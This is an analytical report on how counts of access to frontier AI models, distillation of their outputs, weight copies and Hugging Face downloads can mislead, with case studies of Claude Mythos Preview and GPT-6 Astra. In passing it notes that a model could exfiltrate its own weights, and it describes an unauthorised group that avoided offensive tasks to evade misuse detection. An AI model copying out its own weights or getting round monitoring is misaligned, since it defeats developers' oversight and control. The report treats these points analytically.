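# Gaps in how access to frontier AI models and copying of their weights are counted

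## What a count of model access or copies measures

AI companies, the platforms that host their models and the governments that oversee them publish figures on how far advanced AI models have spread. Some give the number of customers who can use a model or the number of downloads. Others give the number of thefts or of attempts by competitors to copy a model's abilities. Each figure depends on how its publisher defines an instance of access or copying, and excludes anything outside that definition, however important.

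The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could truthfully report that nobody stole the model last year, even if a rival had opened thousands of accounts, put millions of questions to the model and trained its own system on the answers. The rival would then have some of the abilities that the developer paid to create. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing roughly this to its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The accusation did not involve stolen files.

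### Ways to hold or use a model

Someone stealing a model would take the file of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on publishing such files, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes stealing it hard but possible. Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of weights "exfiltration", and either a person or the model itself could carry it out.

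Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API) and never hold its weights. Their software sends requests to servers that hold the model, which return answers. The company running the servers can log each request and close an account, but it cannot take back an answer it has already sent.

With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. This is still less than open source, because developers of open-weight models do not release the training code or the data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same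 report arranges the options on a scale from models no outsider can access, through chat applications and API access, to models whose weights, code and data are all public. Solaiman (2023) proposed a similar scale with six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. "Access" can therefore mean quite different powers, and a count of people with access does not show which powers they have.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do it to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the practice adversarial when someone trains on a model's outputs without authorisation. The student does not receive the teacher's weights. Toner told the senators that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and cannot be used to steal a model wholesale,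 though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases. How much the student learns depends partly on how many outputs its makers can collect and how much computing power they have for training, according to *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers.

Finally, a developer can use a model that nobody outside the organization has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes special versions of released models in internal use, such as those with reduced safety filters. Under the first definition, a count of internally deployed systems would depend on whether such a version is a separate system or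 the public model with different settings.

### Tracked and functional measures

This report uses two labels, which are not established terms, to distinguish the zero in the puzzle from what the rival gained. A tracked measure is the number that a counting system records under its own definition, such as thefts of weights, registered accounts or downloads. A functional measure is the number of parties able to use a capability, or the number of working copies, regardless of how the access or copies were obtained.

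A tracked measure is sometimes a good substitute for a functional one. Someone who wants to know whether a company kept its model weights secure should count thefts of those weights, and if there were none, zero is the right answer. Readers go wrong when they use that zero to judge who else can now do what the model does.

How badly a count of thefts misleads depends on how much capability companies gain through distillation, and the sources disagree about that. Anthropic says the fast progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she finds it unclear from public information how much this helps them and doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. Anthropic has better data on the traffic but also a commercial interest in the conclusion. If Toner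 is right to be cautious, a count of thefts comes closer to the functional measure than the puzzle suggests.

The functional measure is also difficult to apply because capability comes in degrees. A stolen file gives the thief the whole model, but a student model may match its teacher at writing code and fall well short at other tasks. Anyone who counts "parties able to use the capability" therefore has to specify the capability and the level of performance that qualifies.

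### Four choices behind every count

Anyone counting model access or copies must first choose a unit, such as accounts, organisations, requests, tokens (the word fragments in which providers usually measure and bill text), files or running copies. The same activity in Anthropic's case can be counted as three organisations, about 24,000 accounts or more than 16 million exchanges. Converting one unit into another requires further data, because one organisation may run thousands of accounts, and one stolen file may become a hundred running copies or sit unused on a disk.

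A count also depends on which channels it covers, meaning the routes by which someone obtains access or a copy. A developer that counts only its direct customers leaves out people who reach the model through a cloud platform or a reseller. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it describes commercial proxy services that resell it there, spreading their traffic over both Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the conversation logs that build up at such proxies may now be bought and sold, with model training among the uses. A company that buys these logs can obtain the model's outputs without sending the developer a request.

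The third choice is where to observe. A developer can tell from its own servers which account sent a request, but not necessarily which person, who may be one of a reseller's many customers. A download platform can tell that a file was downloaded, but generally not what happens to it afterwards. Anthropic attributed some of the campaigns partly with the help of industry partners who had noticed the same actors on their own platforms. For models in internal use, there may be no outside place to observe from. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into such use, and that most disclosure duties begin only when a developer releases a system externally.

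A count of model access also depends on the period it covers. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. A count of users that begins on the day of the announcement leaves out at least six weeks of staff access. The period also determines whether the figure is a running total or a snapshot. A running total of accounts includes those the company has since closed, so it can rise in a month when a snapshot, which excludes them, falls.

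### The arithmetic of coverage

With these choices made, a simple formula connects the published number to the real one. For each channel, let N be the true number of events and d the share of them that the counting system detects. Let F be the number of false positives, entries in the count that do not correspond to a real event. The reported count R is then

R = Σ (d × N) + F, summed over the included channels only.

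Coverage is the share of all real events that the count correctly contains:

coverage = Σ (d × N) over the included channels ÷ Σ N over all channels.

The second formula leaves out F because a false entry makes the count larger without covering any actual access or copy. All terms in the sums must also use the same unit, since adding accounts in one channel to files in another gives a meaningless number.

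In this invented example, an event is one batch of a model's answers that a competitor obtains for training. Competitors obtain 1,000 batches through direct accounts with the developer, 500 through resellers and 500 by buying conversation logs. The developer sets out to count only extraction through direct accounts, detects 60 percent of it and makes no false accusations.

| Channel | True events | Inside the definition | Share detected | Events in the report |
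| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct accounts | 1,000 | Yes | 60% | 600 |
| Resellers | 500 | No | none | 0 |
| Purchased conversation logs | 500 | No | none | 0 |
| All channels | 2,000 | | | 600 |

The developer publishes the figure 600. The truth is 2,000, so coverage is 30 percent.

The 1,400 missing events have two causes. The developer failed to detect 400 that passed through direct accounts, which is a detection gap. The other 1,000 used channels that the definition excludes, which is a definition gap. Even a perfect detector would raise the reported count only to 1,000 and coverage only to 50 percent, because the definition would still exclude the other 1,000 events.

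Broadening the definition does not by itself find the missing events. Suppose the developer now counts extraction through resellers but can detect only a fifth of it. The report gains 100 events, and coverage rises from 30 to 35 percent. The other 400 reseller events are still missing, but the cause is now a detection gap instead of a definition gap. That is still progress, because outsiders can ask a company how well it detects a channel it claims to count, while they have little reason to ask about a channel the report never mentions.

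Epidemiologists have long made a similar distinction. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) use "under-ascertainment" for the loss of infected people who never see a doctor, whom a clinic-based system cannot record, and "underreporting" for the loss of people who see a doctor but whose cases never reach the health authority. In their illustration, 90 percent of infections cause symptoms, 60 percent of people with symptoms seek care and 55 percent of those cases reach the authority. One thousand reported cases then represent about 3,300 infections, with some rounding along the way. The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because the authority would want to count a patient who stays at home, whereas a company may have chosen to leave resellers out, but both omissions lower the count in the same way.

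AI companies mostly lack a way to estimate N. Epidemiologists can survey households or test blood samples from people who never visited a clinic, then compare the result with the official count. The invented example gives the true totals. A real developer knows R and may have a rough idea of d for its own servers, but it has no obvious equivalent of the household survey for the trade in conversation logs.

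It is also unsafe to apply a coverage figure from one setting to another. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* compiled reporting rates (reported cases divided by estimated true cases) for 32 pathogens across 52 countries. Rates were higher for deadlier diseases and in countries better prepared for epidemics. There is no reason to expect coverage to vary less between a developer's own API and a chain of resellers.

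Detection also changes over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. Gibbons and colleagues note that reporting tends to rise during outbreaks, because awareness is higher and doctors have more reason to test. A developer that has just suffered a well-publicised extraction campaign will probably search harder too. If its detection rate for direct accounts rises from 60 to 80 percent while competitors' behaviour stays the same, the published count rises from 600 to 800, and the problem appears to have grown by a third.

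### Counts that come out too high

The problems described so far make counts too low, but counts can also be too high, most obviously because of double counting. In the proxy networks that Anthropic describes, a new account replaces each one the company bans, so a running total of accounts rises with every ban even if the number of people stays the same. Automated traffic similarly inflates counts of requests or downloads, because a program that fetches the same file every night adds to the total without adding a user.

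Over-broad definitions are harder to correct because the line between extraction and ordinary use is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum lists common methods of adversarial distillation and acknowledges that each has benign uses. Toner expects that many measures against distillation will also flag legitimate activity. Anthropic reports that one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests. Counting all traffic from such a network would include innocent customers, while counting only the most suspicious requests would miss some of the extraction. In a campaign of July 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found more than 4,000 users when it looked for one request pattern over two days and more than 15,000 when it included a wider cluster of related activity. The totals alone don't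 show whether the larger number is more accurate or includes users who weren't involved.

False positives and missed events can also hide each other. If the developer in the invented example also counted 500 false positives, it would report 1,100 events, more than the 1,000 that actually took place through direct accounts. It would still have missed 400 of those 1,000 and detected 30 percent of all events.

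## Download counts for open-weight models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's download counts are a poor guide to how many people or machines run an open-weight model, because they record requests to a server. The company's website is the main place to publish such models. It hosts more than two million models and shows a public download count for each, which journalists and governments quote to show how far a model has spread. Open-weight models should be the easiest to count, since their developers want people to take the weights and nobody hides the transfer.

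### From a request to a download

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a folder of files called a repository. A large model's weights may be split across thirty files, and the repository also holds the tokenizer and a short configuration file, usually config.json, with the settings that software needs to load the model. If Hugging Face counted every file, one person fetching this model would register as more than thirty downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server therefore counts only requests for designated "query files", which by default are config.json and three similar configuration files. Fetching all the files in the thirty-file example adds one download to the total, for config.json.

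Hugging Face counts both GET and HEAD web requests as downloads. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only information about it, such as its size or whether it has changed. A program that already has the model on disk can therefore add to the count when it checks for a newer version, even though it receives no weights.

Hugging Face departs from its default counting rule for some software libraries. For NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit, it counts every download of a file ending in .nemo. It also counts every download of a file in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, often for use on a personal computer. A repository may offer the same model as a dozen GGUF files of different sizes, so copying the whole repository adds twelve downloads. Hugging Face accepts this overcount because most people download a single file.

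The query-file rule can also miss real downloads. If custom code requests only the weight files, the download is not counted, even though the weights give the model its abilities. Downloads also go uncounted when a repository contains no recognised query file. An answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* lists both as common causes. In another thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that downloads through direct links and Hugging Face's own Python library did not raise the count. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and requests for that file were counted.

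Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. Its *Datasets Download Stats* defines one download as all the files that one IP address (the network address of a computer or office) fetches from a dataset within five minutes. A script that requests a model's config.json 100 times in four minutes adds 100 to the model's count, but a script that requests a dataset's files 100 times in four minutes adds one. Twenty colleagues who share an office IP address and fetch a dataset in the same five minutes also add only one. Neither count measures the number of people who download a model or dataset.

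The ordinary statistics that Hugging Face offers to paying organisations are "not deduplicated by user", according to its *Publisher Analytics*. As an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, however, the company exports a log of every request. The log gives the country, the type of request, and a scrambled user ID for people who have logged in or a scrambled IP address for those who have not. A publisher could use it to discard the HEAD requests and count distinct downloaders, though only for its own models. For organisations whose members download models, Hugging Face shows administrators how many bytes each member downloaded but does not record which models they took.

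Even the public all-time download count can fall. A user reported this in June 2026 in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Within five days, the count for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen by a tenth. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue. When the count falls, subtracting yesterday's count from today's to estimate daily downloads gives a negative number.

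### Uncounted copies and automated requests

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses open language models, describes several ways of getting models that Hugging Face's download counts miss. People can download the same weights from other hosts, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Cloud providers and software services may store their own copy and serve customers from it. A firm that has saved a model on its own servers can also share it among departments. US export controls exempt published weights, so there are no licensing records from which to count these copies.

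Download counts can also overstate use because some downloads are automated. Software teams commonly run tests every time someone changes the code, and a test may load a small model to check that loading works. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download the small model OPT-125M although hardly anyone uses it. Lambert and Brand add that bots and repeated downloads by the same user inflate the counts. They also suspect that a small model with a new architecture may attract extra downloads because testers use it to represent every model with that architecture.

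Download counts can both understate and overstate how much a model is used. Suppose a company downloads a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights) once, stores it and runs it on 10,000 processors for its customers. The counter shows one download. Suppose also that a test program loads a tiny model 10,000 times in a month, each time on a freshly wiped machine. The counter shows 10,000 downloads, so the tiny model appears 10,000 times as popular as the large one, even though nobody has read any of its answers.

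Actual download counts also skew toward small models. According to Lambert and Brand, a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, which they attribute to lower running costs and automated testing. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reported in August 2026 that models under 1 billion parameters accounted for 83 percent of all-time downloads and that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. Much of this traffic is surely genuine, because small models are useful for search and document processing. But a total made up mainly of downloads of small and old models is a poor measure of access to frontier capabilities.

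### Two studies of the download record

Lambert and Brand limit their survey to about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and models that only index or classify text, because small specialised models can dominate the totals. They obtained monthly download figures for six leading developers directly from Hugging Face for November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, their program has recorded each model's running total of downloads every day.

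By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in late July 2025. Most of the Chinese total belongs to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, with 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama family. Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

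*The ATOM Report* may overstate the growth in downloads. It reports that total downloads rose sixfold in a year, from 339 million to 2.04 billion, but Lambert and Brand used a statistical filter to remove abnormal spikes only from data before August 2025. Part of the rise could therefore consist of spikes that the filter would have removed. The report also mentions a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period, without reconciling it with the 2.04 billion. The filter may account for the difference.

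For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, which reach back further and allow better cleaning. Their data contain 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. According to a revised version of the paper, these logs count at most one download per user per model per day. Under this rule, the 10,000 automated loads in the invented example would count as about 30 downloads if they all came from one account, and the single corporate download would still count as one. Deduplication reduces overcounting, but copies obtained through channels that Hugging Face does not log remain uncounted.

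They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. For their main analysis, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because they assumed that most later requests come from outdated software that nobody has switched off. This limit is crude because it also excludes downloads by anyone who still relies on a two-year-old model. When they removed the age limit as a test in the revised version, old models visibly dominated, but downloads still spread over more developers at first and then concentrated again in 2025.

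The dataset also includes only models that were public when the team collected the data. If a developer had already deleted a model, its past downloads are missing, although the people who downloaded the weights still have them.

Longpre and colleagues warn that their public dashboard gives slightly different results from their paper because the public figures lack the paper's deduplication. The first version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treated shares of downloads as "market share" and evidence of economic power. In the revised version, they call downloads a proxy for "relative attention and reuse" and say that downloads do not directly measure deployment or revenue. The corporate download example shows why the revised interpretation is safer.

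Definitions also get lost when others repeat a figure. Longpre and colleagues combined the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks into a set of 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributed the same 49.6 percent to "the top 200 most downloaded models" in its report on the state of open source in spring 2026. This looks like a slip, and it makes downloads appear much more concentrated than the study found, because it credits the same share to about one-fourteenth as many models.

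### Derivatives and repackaged copies

Besides downloads, analysts count derivatives, which are new models made from a published one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen model family as evidence of the global uptake of Chinese AI. Other figures for Qwen, also from 2026, are up to three times as high.

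| Source | Month | Qwen derivatives | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | March | over 113,000 | Members of the Qwen family of derivatives |
| Hugging Face | March | over 200,000 | Every model whose uploader tagged it "Qwen" |
| Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research | August | 151,448 | "Qwen-based models" on the site |
| Alibaba, as quoted by Fortune (2026) | August | over 300,000 | Derivatives from the Qwen "ecosystem" |

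Growth explains some of the spread, but the two figures for March come from the same report and differ only in their definition. The number of derivatives also does not equal the number of parties using them, because a derivative is a repository and one person can upload hundreds.

Repackaged models are the hardest to count. Volunteers and software companies often convert a published model to a format such as GGUF or MLX (for Apple computers) and upload it to their own repository. Many also quantize it, storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Anyone who downloads this version can use the original model's abilities, somewhat degraded, but Hugging Face counts the download under the repackager's account.

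Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative only if it has a tag naming its parent model and more than five lifetime downloads, though spam still passed the download threshold in June 2024 and distorted that month's figures. They also exclude GGUF and MLX copies, which would inflate the count without anyone having adapted the model. This exclusion suits a study of who builds on whose model, but a count of people who can run a model should include these copies, because a ready-made file for a laptop may be the version that most people can actually use.

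The omitted traffic is large. In the year to August 2025, three repackaging accounts received more than 22 percent of downloads of models from that year, according to Longpre and colleagues. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent, more than the official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen combined. For some analyses, the team therefore traced each repackaged or adapted model back through its listed parents and credited its downloads to the original developer. If the uploader did not name a parent, the credit stayed with the repackager.

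### Whether rankings survive wrong totals

Lambert and Brand concede that downloads are an imperfect measure, but they argue that the larger trends and the relations between models "largely hold" outside the tracked channels. A ranking can indeed be right when every total is wrong. Let k be the reported count divided by the true number, so that k combines missed copies with false entries. For two models or countries A and B,

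true ratio A/B = reported ratio A/B × (k of B ÷ k of A).

If Hugging Face undercounts or overcounts two models' downloads by the same factor, the errors cancel and the ratio between the reported counts is exact. If the factors differ, the ranking is still correct as long as the ratio between the reported counts is larger than the ratio between the factors.

Comparing countries by Hugging Face downloads fails when one country mostly uses a channel that the platform does not count. Suppose 600 teams in country A run open models, and 40 percent of them download from Hugging Face while the rest use a local host. Country B has 400 such teams, and 90 percent use Hugging Face. The platform then records downloads from 240 teams in A and 360 in B. Country B appears to have 50 percent more teams running open models, although A actually has 200 more.

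To support their defence, Lambert and Brand say that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and are distributed similarly, though they give no coefficient. Their main comparison is with OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and records the tokens processed. Both sources show the balance between countries shifting toward China. The Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months, more steeply than the Chinese share of downloads.

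Download counts and OpenRouter token shares do not agree for individual developers. Qwen dominates downloads, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in January 2026 with 31 percent of tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27 percent there within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads. Meta was second in cumulative downloads but had a recorded token share of zero, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month. A developer with many moderately popular models can be missing from that list.

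OpenRouter's figures are also a weak check on download counts. Longpre and colleagues decided against using them in their study because OpenRouter covers a limited selection of users and models, and its figures favour models that lack an API elsewhere. In *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 2.56 million model repositories for links to public demonstration apps on Hugging Face. Models with more downloads and likes were more likely to appear in apps. However, appearing in apps was not equivalent to serving as the basis for other models, so a ranking on one measure cannot simply replace a ranking on another.

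Lambert and Brand do correct for one known distortion, the advantage of small models. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age:

RAM = downloads of the model ÷ downloads of the tenth-placed model in its size class.

Two weeks after its release, Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads against 84,000 for the tenth-placed model in its size class, which gives it a score of about 9. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, although many small models had more downloads. The score doesn't change if automated tests double the count of every model in a size class, but tests that download only one model still inflate its score.

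In public debate, these distinctions matter most for the Chinese share of downloads. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. The two studies give quite different shares. Those for Lambert and Brand are calculated here from their totals.

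| Source | Basis | China | US | China ÷ US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | Deduplicated downloads of models up to a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.08 |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 1.12 |
| Lambert and Brand | Cumulative downloads of about 1,500 language models to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 1.59 |

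China leads in every row, but its share ranges from 17 to 56 percent depending on the basis used, so a quoted share is hard to interpret without its basis. Much of the variation comes from models that are not assigned to a country. In the figures of Longpre and colleagues, unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 57.6 percent of downloads, and these include repackagers who may be distributing Chinese or American models. Lambert and Brand assign every model on their list to the country where its developer is headquartered.

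The Chinese lead is less secure than three matching rankings suggest, because all three use data from the same platform and share its flaws. By the formula above, American models would lead in Hugging Face's own figures if the count inflated Chinese downloads by just over 12 percent more than American ones. Automated testing might create that difference, given how much of Qwen's total comes from small models. By late May 2026, three Qwen models with 2 billion parameters or fewer had collected 490 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, more than the entire Chinese lead of 428 million in March. Small American models are heavily downloaded too, so automated traffic would weaken the Chinese lead only if it inflated Chinese counts more, and nobody has published a measurement of that difference.

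Leaving out ModelScope downloads probably biases the counts in the opposite direction. Hugging Face observes that people mostly use models from their own region, so users in China who download from a local host are probably taking mainly Chinese models. That would mean Hugging Face's counts understate the Chinese lead. Together with the OpenRouter figures, this makes it likely that Chinese models were ahead by early 2026, though by an unknown margin. The missing downloads would also make a ranking of countries by where users live unreliable, because Hugging Face doesn't record downloads that teams in China make from ModelScope.

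## Who had access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published only the number of partner organisations, not the number of people with access. At least one group that it had never approved was using the model from the day of the announcement. A developer that offers a model only to chosen customers should know who has it, because it approves each customer and the weights stay on servers.

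### Project Glasswing's partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says access is restricted because the model is good at finding and exploiting such flaws, a skill that attackers could use as well as defenders. It names twelve participants, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software.

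One of the twelve is Anthropic, which leaves eleven named outsiders and more than 40 unnamed ones. Anthropic later rounded this to "roughly 50 initial partners". Tech Brew (2026) put the whole group at "some 40-plus", apparently leaving out the named companies.

It is unclear whether the total includes government bodies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had the model in April. Neither agency is among the named participants, and Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials. They may be among the unnamed 40, or they may have had access under a separate arrangement not counted in the total.

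On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total "with access" at about 200. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. The number of partners able to use the model on the day of the announcement could therefore have been anywhere from about 50 to about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, so outsiders could not check how many had met the requirements.

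The starting date is just as imprecise, because Anthropic's own staff and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

### What one organisation stands for

Project Glasswing's named partners range from JPMorganChase, a bank, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Each counts as one partner, however many of its people use the model. Anthropic did not say in April how many people at these organizations used it.

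Anthropic's later rules give some idea of how many people had access. In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a limit of 25 approved users per organisation in that tier, Specialized Access, and 75 in the middle tier, Red Team Access. The lowest tier, Defense Access, has no default limit. If the limit of 25 had applied to all 200 organisations in June, up to 5,000 people could have used the model, and a limit of 75 would have allowed up to 15,000. Because these limits were set later, the real number in April or June may have been far from either figure.

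The October rules use "organisation" to mean an account. A company's account for the Claude application and its account for Claude Console, the site where developers manage API access, are separate organisations, and each needs its own approval. One company could therefore appear twice in a count of approved organisations. In the two upper tiers, every administrator of a Console account also takes up one of the places, even one who never uses the model.

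Contractors complicate the count further. If a company uses outside testers, Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply for itself, so the firm's staff count under the firm's name. A security firm can also get separate approval to use the model for its customers, who receive finished work that its staff have reviewed. Such a firm might serve a hundred customers and still count as one organisation.

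A count of credentials is no easier to convert into a count of people. A credential, such as a login or an API key, proves that a person or program may use the model. An API key is a string of characters that software sends with each request. Several programs can share one key, and one engineer can hold several. Where the October rules allow keys, organisations must replace them at least every seven days, so a single program would add about 52 keys a year to a running total.

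### The group that Anthropic had not approved

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE. The group gained access through a third-party vendor's environment, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

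Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Staff at these vendors may also have access to a restricted model, even if the vendor is not a Glasswing partner.

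Anthropic's statement is about where the intrusion took place, so it could be correct even if the group kept using the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but the company's statement mentioned only Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's June and August announcements about wider access to Mythos models do not include any findings from the investigation. The claims about the group's size and conduct come from Bloomberg's anonymous source.

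### One question, four units

How many had access depends on the unit counted, and Anthropic was best placed to observe the unit that reveals least about who was using the model.

| Unit | Anthropic's figure for April 2026 | Would it include the forum group? | Could Anthropic observe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner organisations | About 50 | No | Yes, because it approved each one |
| Named users | None given | No | Only if partners registered their users |
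| Valid credentials | None given | It would include the credential but not the people sharing it | Partly, depending on who issued them |
| Actual users | None given | Yes | Not directly |

Credentials are only partly observable because partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. What Anthropic sees can differ between these channels. In October, Amazon's Bedrock platform still did not support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic's programme requires by default.

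Actual users are even harder to count, because a request sent with a borrowed credential is accepted like any other. The developer can look for odd behaviour, such as a contractor's account suddenly attacking software, but the forum group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape this kind of detection.

A register of partner users could cover almost everyone with access and still miss every unapproved user. If the 50 partners had ten users each and the forum group had five members, a complete register would list 500 of the 505 people, or 99 percent, but none of the five in the forum group. Anthropic restricted the model to keep unapproved people out, so the test of that restriction is how many unapproved people used it.

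### Whether a handful of users matters

A supporter of the restricted release could reply that access by a few curious people changes little. If Bloomberg's source is right, they did not attack anything. They never held the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found them. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. According to a separate Fortune article (2026), the bigger problem is how fast AI can now find and exploit flaws, which leaves defenders exposed whoever has access.

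The strength of the reply depends first on what the few people with access do. The number of users is a poor guide to possible damage when the model needs so little help. Anthropic says that in its own tests, Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws and developed many of the exploits without human steering. One hostile user with enough computing time could do more harm than a thousand curious ones. Counting tokens would be more informative here than counting users, and Anthropic already has to meter tokens because it charges participants $25 per million for input and $125 per million for output once their free credits run out.

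The group's restraint is also weaker evidence than it seems, because wanting to escape notice is a tactical reason to avoid cyberattacks and would not stop someone who needed to succeed only once.

The number of other groups that gained access is unknown. This one became public because somebody talked to a reporter, and nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that its own monitoring had found the group earlier. An intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet, so the count of one is a minimum. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing amounted to a challenge to outsiders to get in. If so, a restricted release attracts more attempts than an ordinary one.

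Anthropic describes the benefit of Project Glasswing as a window in which defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar models. An unauthorised user is most dangerous in the first weeks of that window, when few of the flaws have been repaired, and less dangerous once rival companies release comparable models. The forum group had the model from the first day. According to Tech Brew's headline, it had the model before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian government networks.

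On the available evidence, the reply is probably right about the damage this group did. But the partner figure still does not show that only approved defenders had the model, because it would have been the same however many intruders there were.

### Access to a model and access to a capability

So far, everyone with access to Mythos Preview has also been able to use its skill at cyberattacks. By contrast, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities more tightly than the model itself. Its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a limited set of organisations would receive the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow over the coming days. The general release refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful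 cyber tools*.

Any single count of "people with access to Astra" is therefore misleading. The number of customers greatly overstates how many people can use the model's full cyber skills, and the number of testers leaves out nearly everyone who can use it for writing, programming or research.

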